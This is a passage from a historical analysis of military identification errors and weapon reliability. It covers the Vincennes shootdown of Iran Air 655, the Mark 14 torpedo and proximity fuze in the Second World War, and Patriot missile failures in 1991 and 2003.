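Fogarty's own timeline gives the renumbering theory some support. Five minutes after takeoff, one operator briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots the Vincennes later reported for its target, and well above the airliner's real speed. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the recorded data with the witnesses' memories and also found support for Rogers's account of confused track numbers. She concluded that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought. But renumbering doesn't explain why several sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which according to the investigators was the height of the falling wreck 33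 seconds after the missile struck.

In all these explanations, the radar was not at fault. The Aegis data were accurate throughout, and people identified the aircraft. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so he relied on his crew's reports. The senior air defense officer beside him had the correct altitude on his own console but did not check it. He later said he had no reason to doubt the sailors making the reports.

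The surface battle made checking harder. Three minutes into the flight, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and the turn threw books and loose equipment across the control room. Rogers had his display set to the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire.

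### What an airliner could have proved

The rules in force required crews to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But crews also had to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe argued that the false F-14 report had therefore made little difference. Without it, the contact would have remained what he called "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers could suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that no such proof came.

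Crowe meant this as a defense of the crew, but it is unclear what proof the airliner's pilot could have given. His civilian IFF code was not enough, because Iranian military aircraft used Mode III too. His position in a commercial air corridor was not enough either, since such corridors covered more than half the Gulf and an attacker might hide in one. Behaving normally was no defense, because the page dated September 1986 in the region's standing orders called suicide attack the most serious threat and warned that the attacker would probably look normal until the last moment. Fogarty thought a ship would be unlikely to see an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but air traffic controllers had assigned Flight 655 to 14,000 feet.

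The remaining evidence was the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings. Cox counts ten, seven on the military distress frequency and three on the international one. The briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had told crews that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. An airliner was about as likely as a fighter to stay silent there, so that silence should hardly have affected the judgment of which it was. Silence on the international frequency was somewhat better evidence, but the pilot was busy with his climb and with air traffic control, and Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening. The standard warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for. US ships could not easily ask air traffic controllers for help, because each ship had only one suitable radio and retuning it could take an hour.

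Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways pilot approaching Dubai followed a US ship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

The crew still had some reason to expect a fighter. An F-14 had patrolled from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, usually in the morning. Flight 655 was the only airliner scheduled to leave there before 12:40 that day, and it took off 27 minutes late. An unidentified aircraft at that hour was perhaps as likely to be an F-14 as an airliner. But a patrolling F-14 was unlikely to be attacking a ship. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February, and two Iranian aircraft had turned away the day before after a US cruiser warned them. The gun battle raised the odds of an attack, because Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during an earlier battle with US forces in April.

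Crowe may have overstated the effect of the "assumed hostile" label. The aircraft was already unidentified, silent and approaching at 20 miles, yet Rogers waited. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If Crist was right, the label alone would not have led Rogers to shoot down the passenger plane, but it meant that a few seconds of bad information were enough for him to do so.

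### Two errors, two verdicts

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist wanted one exception, a non-punitive letter of censure to the air defense officer who had passed on the reports of descent without checking them. Crowe objected because he found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes, and he argued that a letter meant to be private could not serve its purpose amid so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the censure withdrawn. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

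Brindel lost his career after failing to fire, but the captain who shot down the airliner kept his. A senior defense official told the *Los Angeles Times* shortly after the shootdown that if anyone deserved punishment, "you come down on them for the Stark, not for this."

The Navy faulted Brindel for his ship's poor readiness as well as for holding fire. Its missile-defense gun was switched off, its decoy launchers were unarmed, and only one weapons console was staffed. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, were at their stations and sent repeated warnings. A service can reasonably punish a captain for being unprepared and excuse one who makes a mistake in battle. Withdrawing the censure is harder to defend on those grounds, because the air defense officer had also neglected a routine check that would have taken only a glance.

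The military's first account of the shootdown also repeated the crew's mistaken beliefs. Crowe told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* showed that it was climbing, inside the corridor and slower. Crowe also said that the Vincennes had been in international waters, but later admitted that this was wrong. The ship had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters.

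A false positive also had less effect on the rules than a false negative. After the Stark, commanders received revised rules of engagement (ROE). After the Vincennes, Fogarty proposed changes to displays, training and civilian air routes, but he recommended "that no changes be made to the existing ROE". In January 1989, US Navy pilots shot down two Libyan fighters that had not fired on them. A U.S. Naval Institute article on rules of engagement defended the decision, maintaining that the pilots had followed a standard that had been in effect for some time. If only missed attacks lead to new rules, the threshold for firing can fall after a missed attack without rising again after a mistaken shootdown.

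### The view from the Sides

Commander David Carlson captained the frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and watched the same aircraft on his own radar. He had heard it reported as an F-14. He aimed his missile radar at it, which should have alarmed a fighter pilot, but the aircraft did not react. It kept climbing, gave off no F-14 signals and was not heading for his ship. Carlson judged that it was not a threat. Two members of his crew recalled identifying it as the regular civilian flight.

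In the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, Carlson says the cruiser's crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do and that the ship's aggressiveness had earned it the nickname "Robo Cruiser". He suspected that the helicopter had threatened the gunboats and that they had fired only warning shots in response. If so, Rogers helped bring about the battle that later left him so little time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* recounts an earlier incident in which another officer feared that Rogers would provoke an Iranian warship, and headquarters ordered the cruiser to back off. Rogers dated that encounter differently and portrayed himself as cautious.

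Carlson wrote after the outcome was known, and he admitted that he had failed to press the Vincennes to recheck the IFF reading. According to Cox, he had assumed that the Aegis cruiser had better information than he did. The cruiser's reputation for accuracy was thus part of the reason he did not insist on his own assessment, which was correct.

The Sides operated in the same region under the same rules and did not fire, so the written threshold alone cannot explain why the Vincennes did. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Rogers, the Vincennes's captain, because the aircraft was flying toward his ship and Carlson, who commanded the Sides, was not in a gunfight. Crews had also differed a year earlier, when the Coontz challenged an Iraqi jet at 39 miles and the Stark waited until one had fired. The rules of engagement left captains wide discretion, and a revision that stressed self-defense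 could affect an eager captain more than a cautious one.

### The Stark or the wider fighting?

Crowe wrote that commanders received the revised rules "as a result of" the attack on the Stark, and the U.S. Naval Institute's article on rules of engagement gives the same explanation. The attack almost certainly caused the 1987 revision. Fogarty also listed it among the things on Rogers's mind, but it is much less certain that the attack caused the shootdown.

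The rules that governed Rogers dated from 23 May 1988, a year after the attack. By then Iran had mined the Gulf, damaging a tanker under US escort and a US frigate, and had hit another American-flagged tanker with a missile. On 18 April 1988 US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms and sank or badly damaged three Iranian vessels. That day the crew of the cruiser Wainwright also fired on and damaged an Iranian fighter that kept approaching despite repeated warnings. Cox records that President Reagan then allowed US ships to attack Iranian warships caught attacking neutral shipping, a wider authority than self-defense. Intelligence reports before 3 July warned of aircraft and boats fitted for suicide attacks and of a possible assault over the Fourth of July weekend.

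Although an Iraqi pilot hit the Stark, the crew of the Vincennes applied the "assumed enemy" label to aircraft from Iran. Lessons from the Stark could explain a general readiness to shoot, but fear of Iranian aircraft in particular had more to do with the clashes with Iran. The date when the crew began using the label might show which of the two led to it, but the investigators did not give one.

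The timing also suggests that a lower threshold for firing did not cause the shootdown by itself. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the region in mid-1988. If traffic was similar earlier, over 40,000 flights passed between the September 1987 warning to pilots and the July shootdown without a US ship destroying an airliner. A lower threshold could still have raised the risk to each flight, since even a much higher risk might produce no shootdown for months. But the shootdown happened only after a surface battle, a false IFF reading and a false report that the airliner was descending.

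The most plausible account is that the attack on the Stark made captains more willing to use authority they already had, and the fighting with Iran gave them more reasons to use it. The first change came from the institution, while the second was partly a rational response to a higher base rate of attack, consistent with the threshold formula. A single shootdown is not enough to measure how much each contributed.

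### Kamikazes and Flight 752

The US Navy had faced a worse version of this problem in the Pacific. From October 1944, Japanese kamikaze pilots deliberately crashed into American ships, and some followed US carrier aircraft home to avoid detection. A single missed attacker could cripple a ship. The carrier force stationed destroyers far out toward the enemy and made returning pilots circle one of them while American fighters looked for intruders. Crews presumed aircraft approaching by any other route were hostile.

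This procedure lowered the threshold for firing on some aircraft, but it also gave friendly pilots a reliable way to identify themselves, which the crew of Flight 655 lacked. Ships' gunners still shot down American aircraft, including fighters that had chased kamikazes into range of the guns. We can't tell from these losses how far the threshold fell, because the sky was also more crowded and a fighter diving after a kamikaze looks much like a second kamikaze.

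Iran's shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shows that a force can become quicker to fire even if its defenses have not missed an attack. On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defense crews waited for a counterattack. Hours later, one crew fired two missiles at the airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

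Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had not realigned its radar after moving the launcher, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without the required approval. On that account, the written rule stayed strict, but the operator broke it because he expected an attack and his radar was misaligned. The government had also left the airport open, and other airliners had taken off safely that morning. Because an incoming missile was much rarer than an ordinary departure, the crew needed more evidence than a single track on a misaligned radar.

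## Fielding weapons before they work reliably

A force can also accept more errors by giving its crews a weapon that still fails often. Officials can send an unfinished weapon to the front with its known faults, or keep using the old one until engineers finish the new one. Waiting does little harm in peacetime because nobody is attacking, but in war people may die whom the unfinished weapon would have saved.

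### When early use saves lives

Early use helps if the new weapon does more good per shot than the old one, after subtracting any harm its failures do to its own side. If r is the share of shots that work, the condition is:

**r × benefit of a working shot − (1 − r) × harm of a failed shot > benefit of a shot from the old weapon**

Suppose a failure wastes a shot but does no other harm. A weapon that does eight times as much good as the old one when it works then needs to work only slightly more than one time in eight to do more good on average.

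The total gain is this margin multiplied by the number of shots crews fire before a better version would have arrived. If engineers need only another week to finish that version, early use gains little. It can even lead to more deaths if it delays the better version, for example by keeping engineers busy with repairs, or if the enemy captures the weapon and learns to defeat it.

Officials can apply the condition only if they know r, which requires tests that resemble combat. They also have to count the harm to everyone near the weapon, and crews must be able to tell when it fails. A crew that wrongly believes a new weapon works will not go back to the old one, and may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

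### Half the proximity fuzes failed

At the start of the Second World War, the US Navy's larger anti-aircraft guns relied on time fuzes, which explode a shell a set number of seconds after firing. A small error in the target's estimated distance makes such a shell burst harmlessly. A proximity fuze contains a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, and explodes the shell when the echo from an aircraft becomes strong enough, at about 70 feet. Its glass tubes had to survive 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity.

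On 29 January 1942 engineers fired a batch of these fuzes from a five-inch gun over water. Howeth (1963), in *The Proximity Fuze*, reports that 52 percent worked as they neared the surface at the end of a five-mile flight. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, told a manufacturer to begin pilot production at once. According to *A New Perspective*, an article in *The Submarine Review*, the bureau had required a success rate of 50 percent, very low by its normal standards. It also committed more than $50 million to the fuze before anyone had fired one at a real target.

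In August 1942 the cruiser Cleveland tested the fuze against three radio-controlled planes. Only about a tenth of the gun crews had any experience, but they destroyed all three planes with four bursts. Full production began in September, and on 5 January 1943 the cruiser Helena became the first ship to shoot down a Japanese aircraft with the fuze.

The 50 percent requirement was easier to defend than it sounds. The Bureau of Ordnance's *VT Fuzes for Projectiles and Spin-Stabilized Rockets* (1946), a manual for ships' crews, compares proximity fuzes with time fuzes at different levels of reliability and accuracy. The table shows how many times more effective proximity-fuzed fire was.

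| Share of proximity fuzes that work | Half the shells pass within 100 feet of the target | Half the shells pass within 200 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 4 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.5 |

The advantage falls roughly in proportion to reliability. If that pattern continued below 50 percent, the two fuzes would be equally effective once the proximity fuze's reliability fell to about 12 percent with the more accurate gunnery, or 20 percent with the less accurate. The bureau's requirement therefore left a wide margin, although officials in January 1942 did not have the combat reports that later supported these estimates.

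Results from 1943 fit the table. Howeth counts about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed five-inch shells fired that year, and the Navy credited 51 percent of its hits on aircraft to the proximity fuze. That is about three times as many hits per shell as with the time fuze. Gunners may have saved the new shells for the targets that suited them best, which would exaggerate the difference.

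Factory-made fuzes reached 70 percent reliability within months of the first trial. The 1946 manual gives 65 to 90 percent for new fuzes, depending on the model. Heat and damp in storage then lowered reliability by damaging the electrical parts. The dry batteries in the first models lasted only about six months, so a fuze that had worked at the factory might fail when a ship fired it.

Combat also showed that the fuze was less reliable against torpedo planes, which attacked low over the water, because echoes from the waves could set it off too early or stop it from arming. According to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, the first fuzes with a circuit to suppress these echoes date from May 1944. If the Navy had waited for that improvement, its ships would have gone without the fuze for 16 months in which it already worked well against higher aircraft.

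A dud fired over water usually wasted one of the Navy's shells, but the enemy might have picked up a dud on land and copied the fuze. The Allied chiefs of staff therefore restricted the fuze to use over water until 1944.

### One muzzle burst in a million

A shell that explodes just outside the gun, called a muzzle burst, can kill the crew, so engineers tolerated far fewer muzzle bursts than duds. The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University, which ran the fuze's development, allowed no more than one muzzle burst in a million rounds. The Navy was willing to begin production with half of all fuzes failing, a rate 500,000 times as high.

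The condition for early use explains why both standards could be reasonable. If the average benefit of a time-fuzed shell is 1, then with the less accurate gunnery in the table, a proximity-fuzed shell at 50 percent reliability is worth 2.5, a gain of 1.5 per shot. If a muzzle burst does as much harm as 10,000 time-fuzed shells do good, one burst in about 6,700 shots would cancel that gain. At one burst in a million shots, the expected harm is 0.01 per shot, less than 1 percent of the gain.

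The Navy did not relax this standard to save time. Early fuzes had only an electrical delay, and engineers also wanted a mechanical clock to keep the shell from exploding in the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of flight. They did not have a satisfactory clock until the middle of 1942, and they planned the trial aboard the Cleveland only after that.

People farther from the gun had less protection. In test firings, about half of all failures were premature bursts, mostly within 3,000 yards of the gun. Under the 1946 manual, crews were to allow for these bursts when firing over friendly ships and troops. A shell that missed its target was also dangerous as it fell, because radio waves reflected from a friendly ship could set it off just as those from an enemy aircraft could.

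A device that destroyed the shell after it missed would have reduced this second danger, but the US Navy was still developing one for its fuzes in 1946. The British had asked for one in their version, but when work on it fell behind, manufacturers built the fuze without it. The US Army's fuzes for use against ground targets had no reliable way to prevent early bursts above its own troops. They also put friendly observation planes in constant danger, according to the Naval Historical Center.

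The one-in-a-million limit covered only the people who fired the shell, so sailors on the next ship had to rely on the gunners' care. Bursts farther away were less likely to hit anyone, which justifies some of the difference. But the published standard gives no comparable limit for casualties on other ships, so it is impossible to tell whether officials weighed that risk or accepted it without weighing it.

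### The Mark 14's two test shots

The Bureau of Ordnance had accepted another weapon in 1926 after a 50 percent success rate in only two test shots. The weapon, a magnetic exploder for torpedoes later known as the Mark 6, was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the torpedo beneath the hull, where a ship has no armor. *A New Perspective* describes both shots, which were fired at an old submarine. One torpedo passed underneath without exploding, and the other sank it.

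Two shots are far too few to measure reliability. A device that works one time in five is as likely to produce one success in two attempts as one that works four times in five. The proximity fuze's 52 percent must have come from at least 21 shots, since no smaller number gives that percentage.

The fuze trial also led to further trials, while the sinking of the submarine ended realistic testing of the exploder. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Navy's history of the bureau, nobody fired another live torpedo with the magnetic exploder at a target before the war. One reason was money, as a destroyer torpedo of the same generation cost $10,000. Another was secrecy, as the bureau hid the exploder even from the submarine crews who were to use it and began training selected officers only in the summer of 1941.

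The US Navy used the exploder in the Mark 14, its submarines' main torpedo when the war began. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, identifies three defects and reports that 21 months passed before the Navy had corrected them all.

| Defect | Why peacetime tests missed it | When the Navy dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep | The instrument for checking depth had the same error as the depth control | August 1942 |
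| The magnetic exploder went off too early | Most tests took place at one magnetic latitude | Mid-1943, by switching it off |
| The contact exploder jammed on a direct hit | Practice torpedoes ran under their targets, and later torpedoes were faster | Autumn 1943 |

The depth error persisted because the recorder used to check the torpedo's depth had the same flaw as its depth control. Engineers had placed both where the water pressure differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth. When they fired torpedoes through nets as a separate check, the results disagreed with the recorder, but the engineers trusted the recorder. Practice warheads were also lighter than real ones, so tests with them didn't show the effect of the extra explosive that the bureau kept adding.

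A warning came in 1938, when about half of a destroyer unit's torpedoes malfunctioned off California. Many came up covered in mud from 90 feet down. The bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

### Crews against the bureau

In the first weeks of fighting around the Philippine island of Luzon, submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks and sank only three ships. Captains suspected the torpedoes, but a team the bureau sent to Pearl Harbor in late January 1942 blamed the crews. A staff officer there recalled that the team's leader had secretly turned a torpedo's gyroscope backward during an inspection, apparently to see whether the crew would notice. They did, but his report still held them responsible.

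On 20 June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in western Australia, had his crews fire torpedoes through fishing nets. The torpedoes ran an average of 11 feet too deep. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The bureau replied that Lockwood's crews had balanced the torpedoes incorrectly, so he repeated the test and got the same result. On 1 August, nearly eight months after Pearl Harbor, the bureau told the fleet about the error.

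The bureau admitted some faults. In January 1942 it had warned crews that the older Mark 10 torpedo ran four feet too deep. It had much more confidence in the newer Mark 14 and was slower to doubt it.

Correcting the depth revealed the next defect, a magnetic exploder that could fire too early. The bureau had advised captains to aim 10 feet below a ship's keel, and the depth error added another 10 feet, which was often too far for the exploder to work. Once captains allowed for the error, torpedoes ran closer to the surface and entered a ship's magnetic field some distance from its hull, and some exploded as much as 50 feet too early.

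A premature explosion could look like a hit from a submarine. Crews believed that about 10 percent of torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau's analysis of combat reports put the figure at no more than 2 percent. The fleet's own reports also made the torpedo look reliable. In mid-1943, its Pearl Harbor submarine command listed only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Human error was a plausible explanation for low hit rates, because some captains reported hits with over 60 percent of their shots and others with under 10 percent.

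Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, finally ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder. Matthews dates the order to June 1943, while *Torpedoes* dates it to 24 July. Submarines under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie in the southwest Pacific kept using it until the spring of 1944. Christie had helped to develop the exploder as a young officer. According to *Torpedoes*, he knew that it was unsatisfactory but feared that the Navy would abandon a promising idea if he stopped using it too.

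With the magnetic part switched off, a torpedo had to strike a ship to explode, and crews discovered the third defect, which was that a torpedo could hit its target and still not explode. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa crippled a large Japanese tanker and then fired one torpedo after another at it, but none exploded. Its captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for inspection. On 31 August crews fired three live torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, and the third failed to explode. A diver attached a line to the live warhead so that the crews could raise it and take it apart.

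The firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a direct hit, friction slowed the pin or the impact bent its guides, but the pin worked in a glancing blow. The most accurate shots were therefore among the most likely to fail, so a captain's hit rate was a poor guide to his skill. The Pearl Harbor crews made a lighter pin, which the bureau adopted with a stronger spring.

### What the war changed

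The Navy made its crucial mistake with the Mark 14 torpedo in peacetime, although the weapon is often cited as an example of wartime failure. As with the Mode 4 identification equipment, failures in peacetime exercises killed no one. Once the war began, the errors had serious consequences, and crews had a reason to demand tests.

The wartime shortage of torpedoes did make the problem worse in one way. The Navy told captains to use only the magnetic exploder, hoping to sink each ship with a single torpedo. The condition for early use assumes that crews have an alternative, and this order took it away. The order also saved few torpedoes if captains had to fire again after a failure.

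The Mark 15, a destroyer torpedo, is a clearer case of lower wartime quality. A new factory at Forest Park, Illinois, began delivering it in 1943. Cadmium was scarce, so workers plated some internal parts with zinc, which corroded and clogged the engine's water supply. The Navy had to recall torpedoes and replate the parts. It bought about 11,000 Mark 15s during the war and still had almost 9,000 in store when Japan surrendered. The torpedoes left in storage saved no lives, however quickly they were made, but officials could not have known in 1943 how few they would need, since Germany still had powerful warships.

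Early failures also made later improvements harder to introduce. *A New Perspective* defends the bureau by citing the much better exploders it developed before the war ended. But captains had lost confidence, and after April 1944 no submarine in the Pacific used the magnetic feature of the Mark 6, so the bureau could no longer test its continuing improvements in combat.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

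In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army quickly corrected an error in the Patriot missile defense system but delivered the correction too late. On 25 February an Iraqi Scud missile struck a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, traced the Patriot's failure to its software. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) notes that the system had never before defended against a Scud and that nobody had expected it to run continuously for long periods.

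The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count had reached 100 × 60 × 60 × 10, or 3.6 million, so the total error was:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

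A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. After first detecting an object, the Patriot predicted where it would be a moment later and searched only there. The clock error shifted the search area away from the missile, so the battery never fired. This kind of false negative became more likely the longer the computer stayed on.

Programmers had finished a corrected version of the software by 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack killed the soldiers. The Army had warned crews about very long running times but had not said how long was too long, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

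Crews could have avoided the problem without the new software by restarting the computer, which set its clock back to zero. The error was less than three hundredths of a second after eight hours, so restarting every eight hours would have kept it small. The Army could have radioed a one-line order to do this while the software was still on its way.

Despite the failure, the Army may still have been right to use the Patriot against Scuds, because the barracks would otherwise have had no missile defense. By the condition for early use, even a modest success rate could have been worth having. But nobody knew the rate with confidence, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the Army's main documents did not support its claim of a 70 percent success rate.

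### When combat use corrects errors

The proximity fuze and the Mark 14 are worth comparing because the same bureau was responsible for both during the same war. In *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, Allard credits the fuze's success partly to naval officers who alternated between technical posts and service at sea, and so knew what crews needed. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Christie also moved from torpedo design to a command at sea, where he defended the exploder he had worked on.

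Allard's other explanation is more convincing. One laboratory was responsible for the fuze from research through testing and quality control, and its scientists went to the war zones to work with the crews. In September 1941 the project's head, the physicist Merle Tuve, asked the Navy for "constant and unsolicited" advice from experienced officers because he wanted to hear about problems before his staff knew enough to ask. Putting one organisation in charge was not enough by itself. The torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, also combined design, production and testing, but unlike the fuze laboratory, it trusted its own instruments over reports from the fleet.

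The fuze's developers also kept testing after production began. In October 1942, when factories were making about 500 fuzes a day, APL had a tenth of each day's output flown across the country for test firing. During the war, ships could test their own stocks and exchange a bad batch without having to persuade the bureau that the whole design was faulty. By 1946 the bureau had ended this arrangement and was deciding on recalls centrally, using reports from all ships.

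Some of the difference came from the weapons themselves. Sailors could see whether a shell burst beside an aircraft, in front of it or not at all. A torpedo ran out of sight, often at night, and a captain under attack could rarely stay to find out why it had failed. Shells were also much cheaper to test. These differences excuse some of the delay over the Mark 14, but not the bureau's rejection of Lockwood's first net test, which was cheap, simple and easy to repeat.

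Crews can also compare weapons when they have a choice. The 1946 manual recommended that proximity fuzes make up only 50 to 75 percent of a ship's five-inch and three-inch shells, partly because bursts from time fuzes helped gunners correct their aim. The Navy introduced the electric Mark 18 torpedo in May 1943, while its battery still needed constant care, and left its use voluntary until a better battery arrived that autumn. At first, most captains preferred the Mark 14, despite its faults. In the last six months of the war, at least 65 percent of the torpedoes submarines fired were Mark 18s.

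Secrecy slowed the correction of faults only when it kept a weapon from its users. The fuze was one of the war's most closely guarded secrets, but its developers trained crews before those crews used it. Submariners had almost no chance to try the magnetic exploder before they depended on it.

In 1943 Admiral William Blandy, the head of the bureau, told Newport that much of its wartime work on torpedoes should have been done years earlier. He ordered it never again to adopt a torpedo device as standard without testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle. The order set no minimum success rate. A fuze that failed half the time could have met it, because the Navy had measured the fuze's failure rate and fired it from a warship at moving aircraft. The magnetic exploder could not have met the order, however reliable it was, because the Navy had adopted it without such realistic testing.

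## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army tested the Patriot far more realistically than the Navy had tested its magnetic torpedo exploder. In exercises between the 1991 Gulf War and 2002, the Patriot repeatedly targeted friendly aircraft, but the Army had not fully corrected the problem when it invaded Iraq in March 2003. Within two weeks, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both Patriot crews believed they were firing at missiles. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his jet.

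### A mode designed for nuclear war

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles that was in service briefly in the 1970s. One of the Patriot's engineers told Hawley that the manufacturer had adapted Safeguard's rules for engaging targets. Once someone authorized Safeguard to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. That suited a system meant to hit warheads at the edge of space, because there are no friendly aircraft there and a single missed warhead could destroy a city.

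The Patriot covers the lower atmosphere, where friendly aircraft are common and easier to confuse with targets. Yet its automatic mode remained nearly all-or-nothing, giving crews few chances to influence the computer's decisions. Some in the Army wanted to make it the normal operating mode. Hawley worked on studies of the system from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. The studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it. The mode stayed in the software because it already existed and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

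In 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that the Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. The General Accounting Office later found that the strongest evidence supported only about 9 percent of the reported intercepts, a figure Boese cites in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The war was also a poor test of false positives. Hawley heard of several close calls between Patriots in automatic mode and friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and he believes the Army became complacent.

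In 1992 Hawley urged the people developing the Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, without success. He summarised the research on how people supervise automated systems in an unpublished paper. A version of it, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), was published only after the shootdowns, so it is weak evidence of exactly what he had predicted. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) gives his account some support, because it shows that he was already working on the subject for the Army. He also recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's shootdown inquiry had a copy of the unpublished paper and said it "predicted everything that happened".

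After the 1991 war, the Army staffed the Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Officers also spent the next 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft "atrophied", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*.

### What the exercises showed

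CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quotes a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests from the early 1990s. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot would have shot down four F-16s flying in formation if its simulated missiles had been real.

Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing office for most of the 1990s, told CBS that hitting targets had received more money and attention than avoiding friendly fire. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed two decades of reports on how soldiers worked with the system. He found that software upgrades had not fully fixed the misclassification of aircraft and that warnings about it had not reached crews' training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but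 nobody had tested that assumption. When operators did badly in tests, officials usually called it a training problem to fix later, and most of these problems never were fixed.

The Army therefore relied on its crews to make up for a known fault while giving them less training to do so. Hawley does not identify anyone who formally decided to accept the resulting risk.

### False missiles before the invasion

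The problem reappeared in Kuwait in the weeks before the war. Riggs (2004), a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, describes what he saw there in *Blue On Blue*. The battalion's radar screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

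An officer reported the false tracks to higher command every day. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce them, so crews could not practise recognising them. A battery in Jordan had already encountered the same problem, but the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) acknowledges that Patriot units in different countries did not share information about such anomalies.

The crews also had good reason to fear a false negative. Intelligence officers expected Iraq to fire missiles with chemical warheads. Some Iraqi rockets had such short flights that crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement despite the false tracks, and a battalion could still fire without asking a higher headquarters.

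### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defense. The Patriot missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

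The most detailed public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarizes an inquiry that examined the wreckage and flight recorder and heard American and British witnesses, and it lists eight contributing factors.

The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using very broad criteria, which programmers had based on weapons from all over the world. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They had about a minute to decide, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system rather than to identify false alarms.

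The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit display did not show. The crew did not know the IFF was broken, so they could not follow the procedure for a broken IFF.

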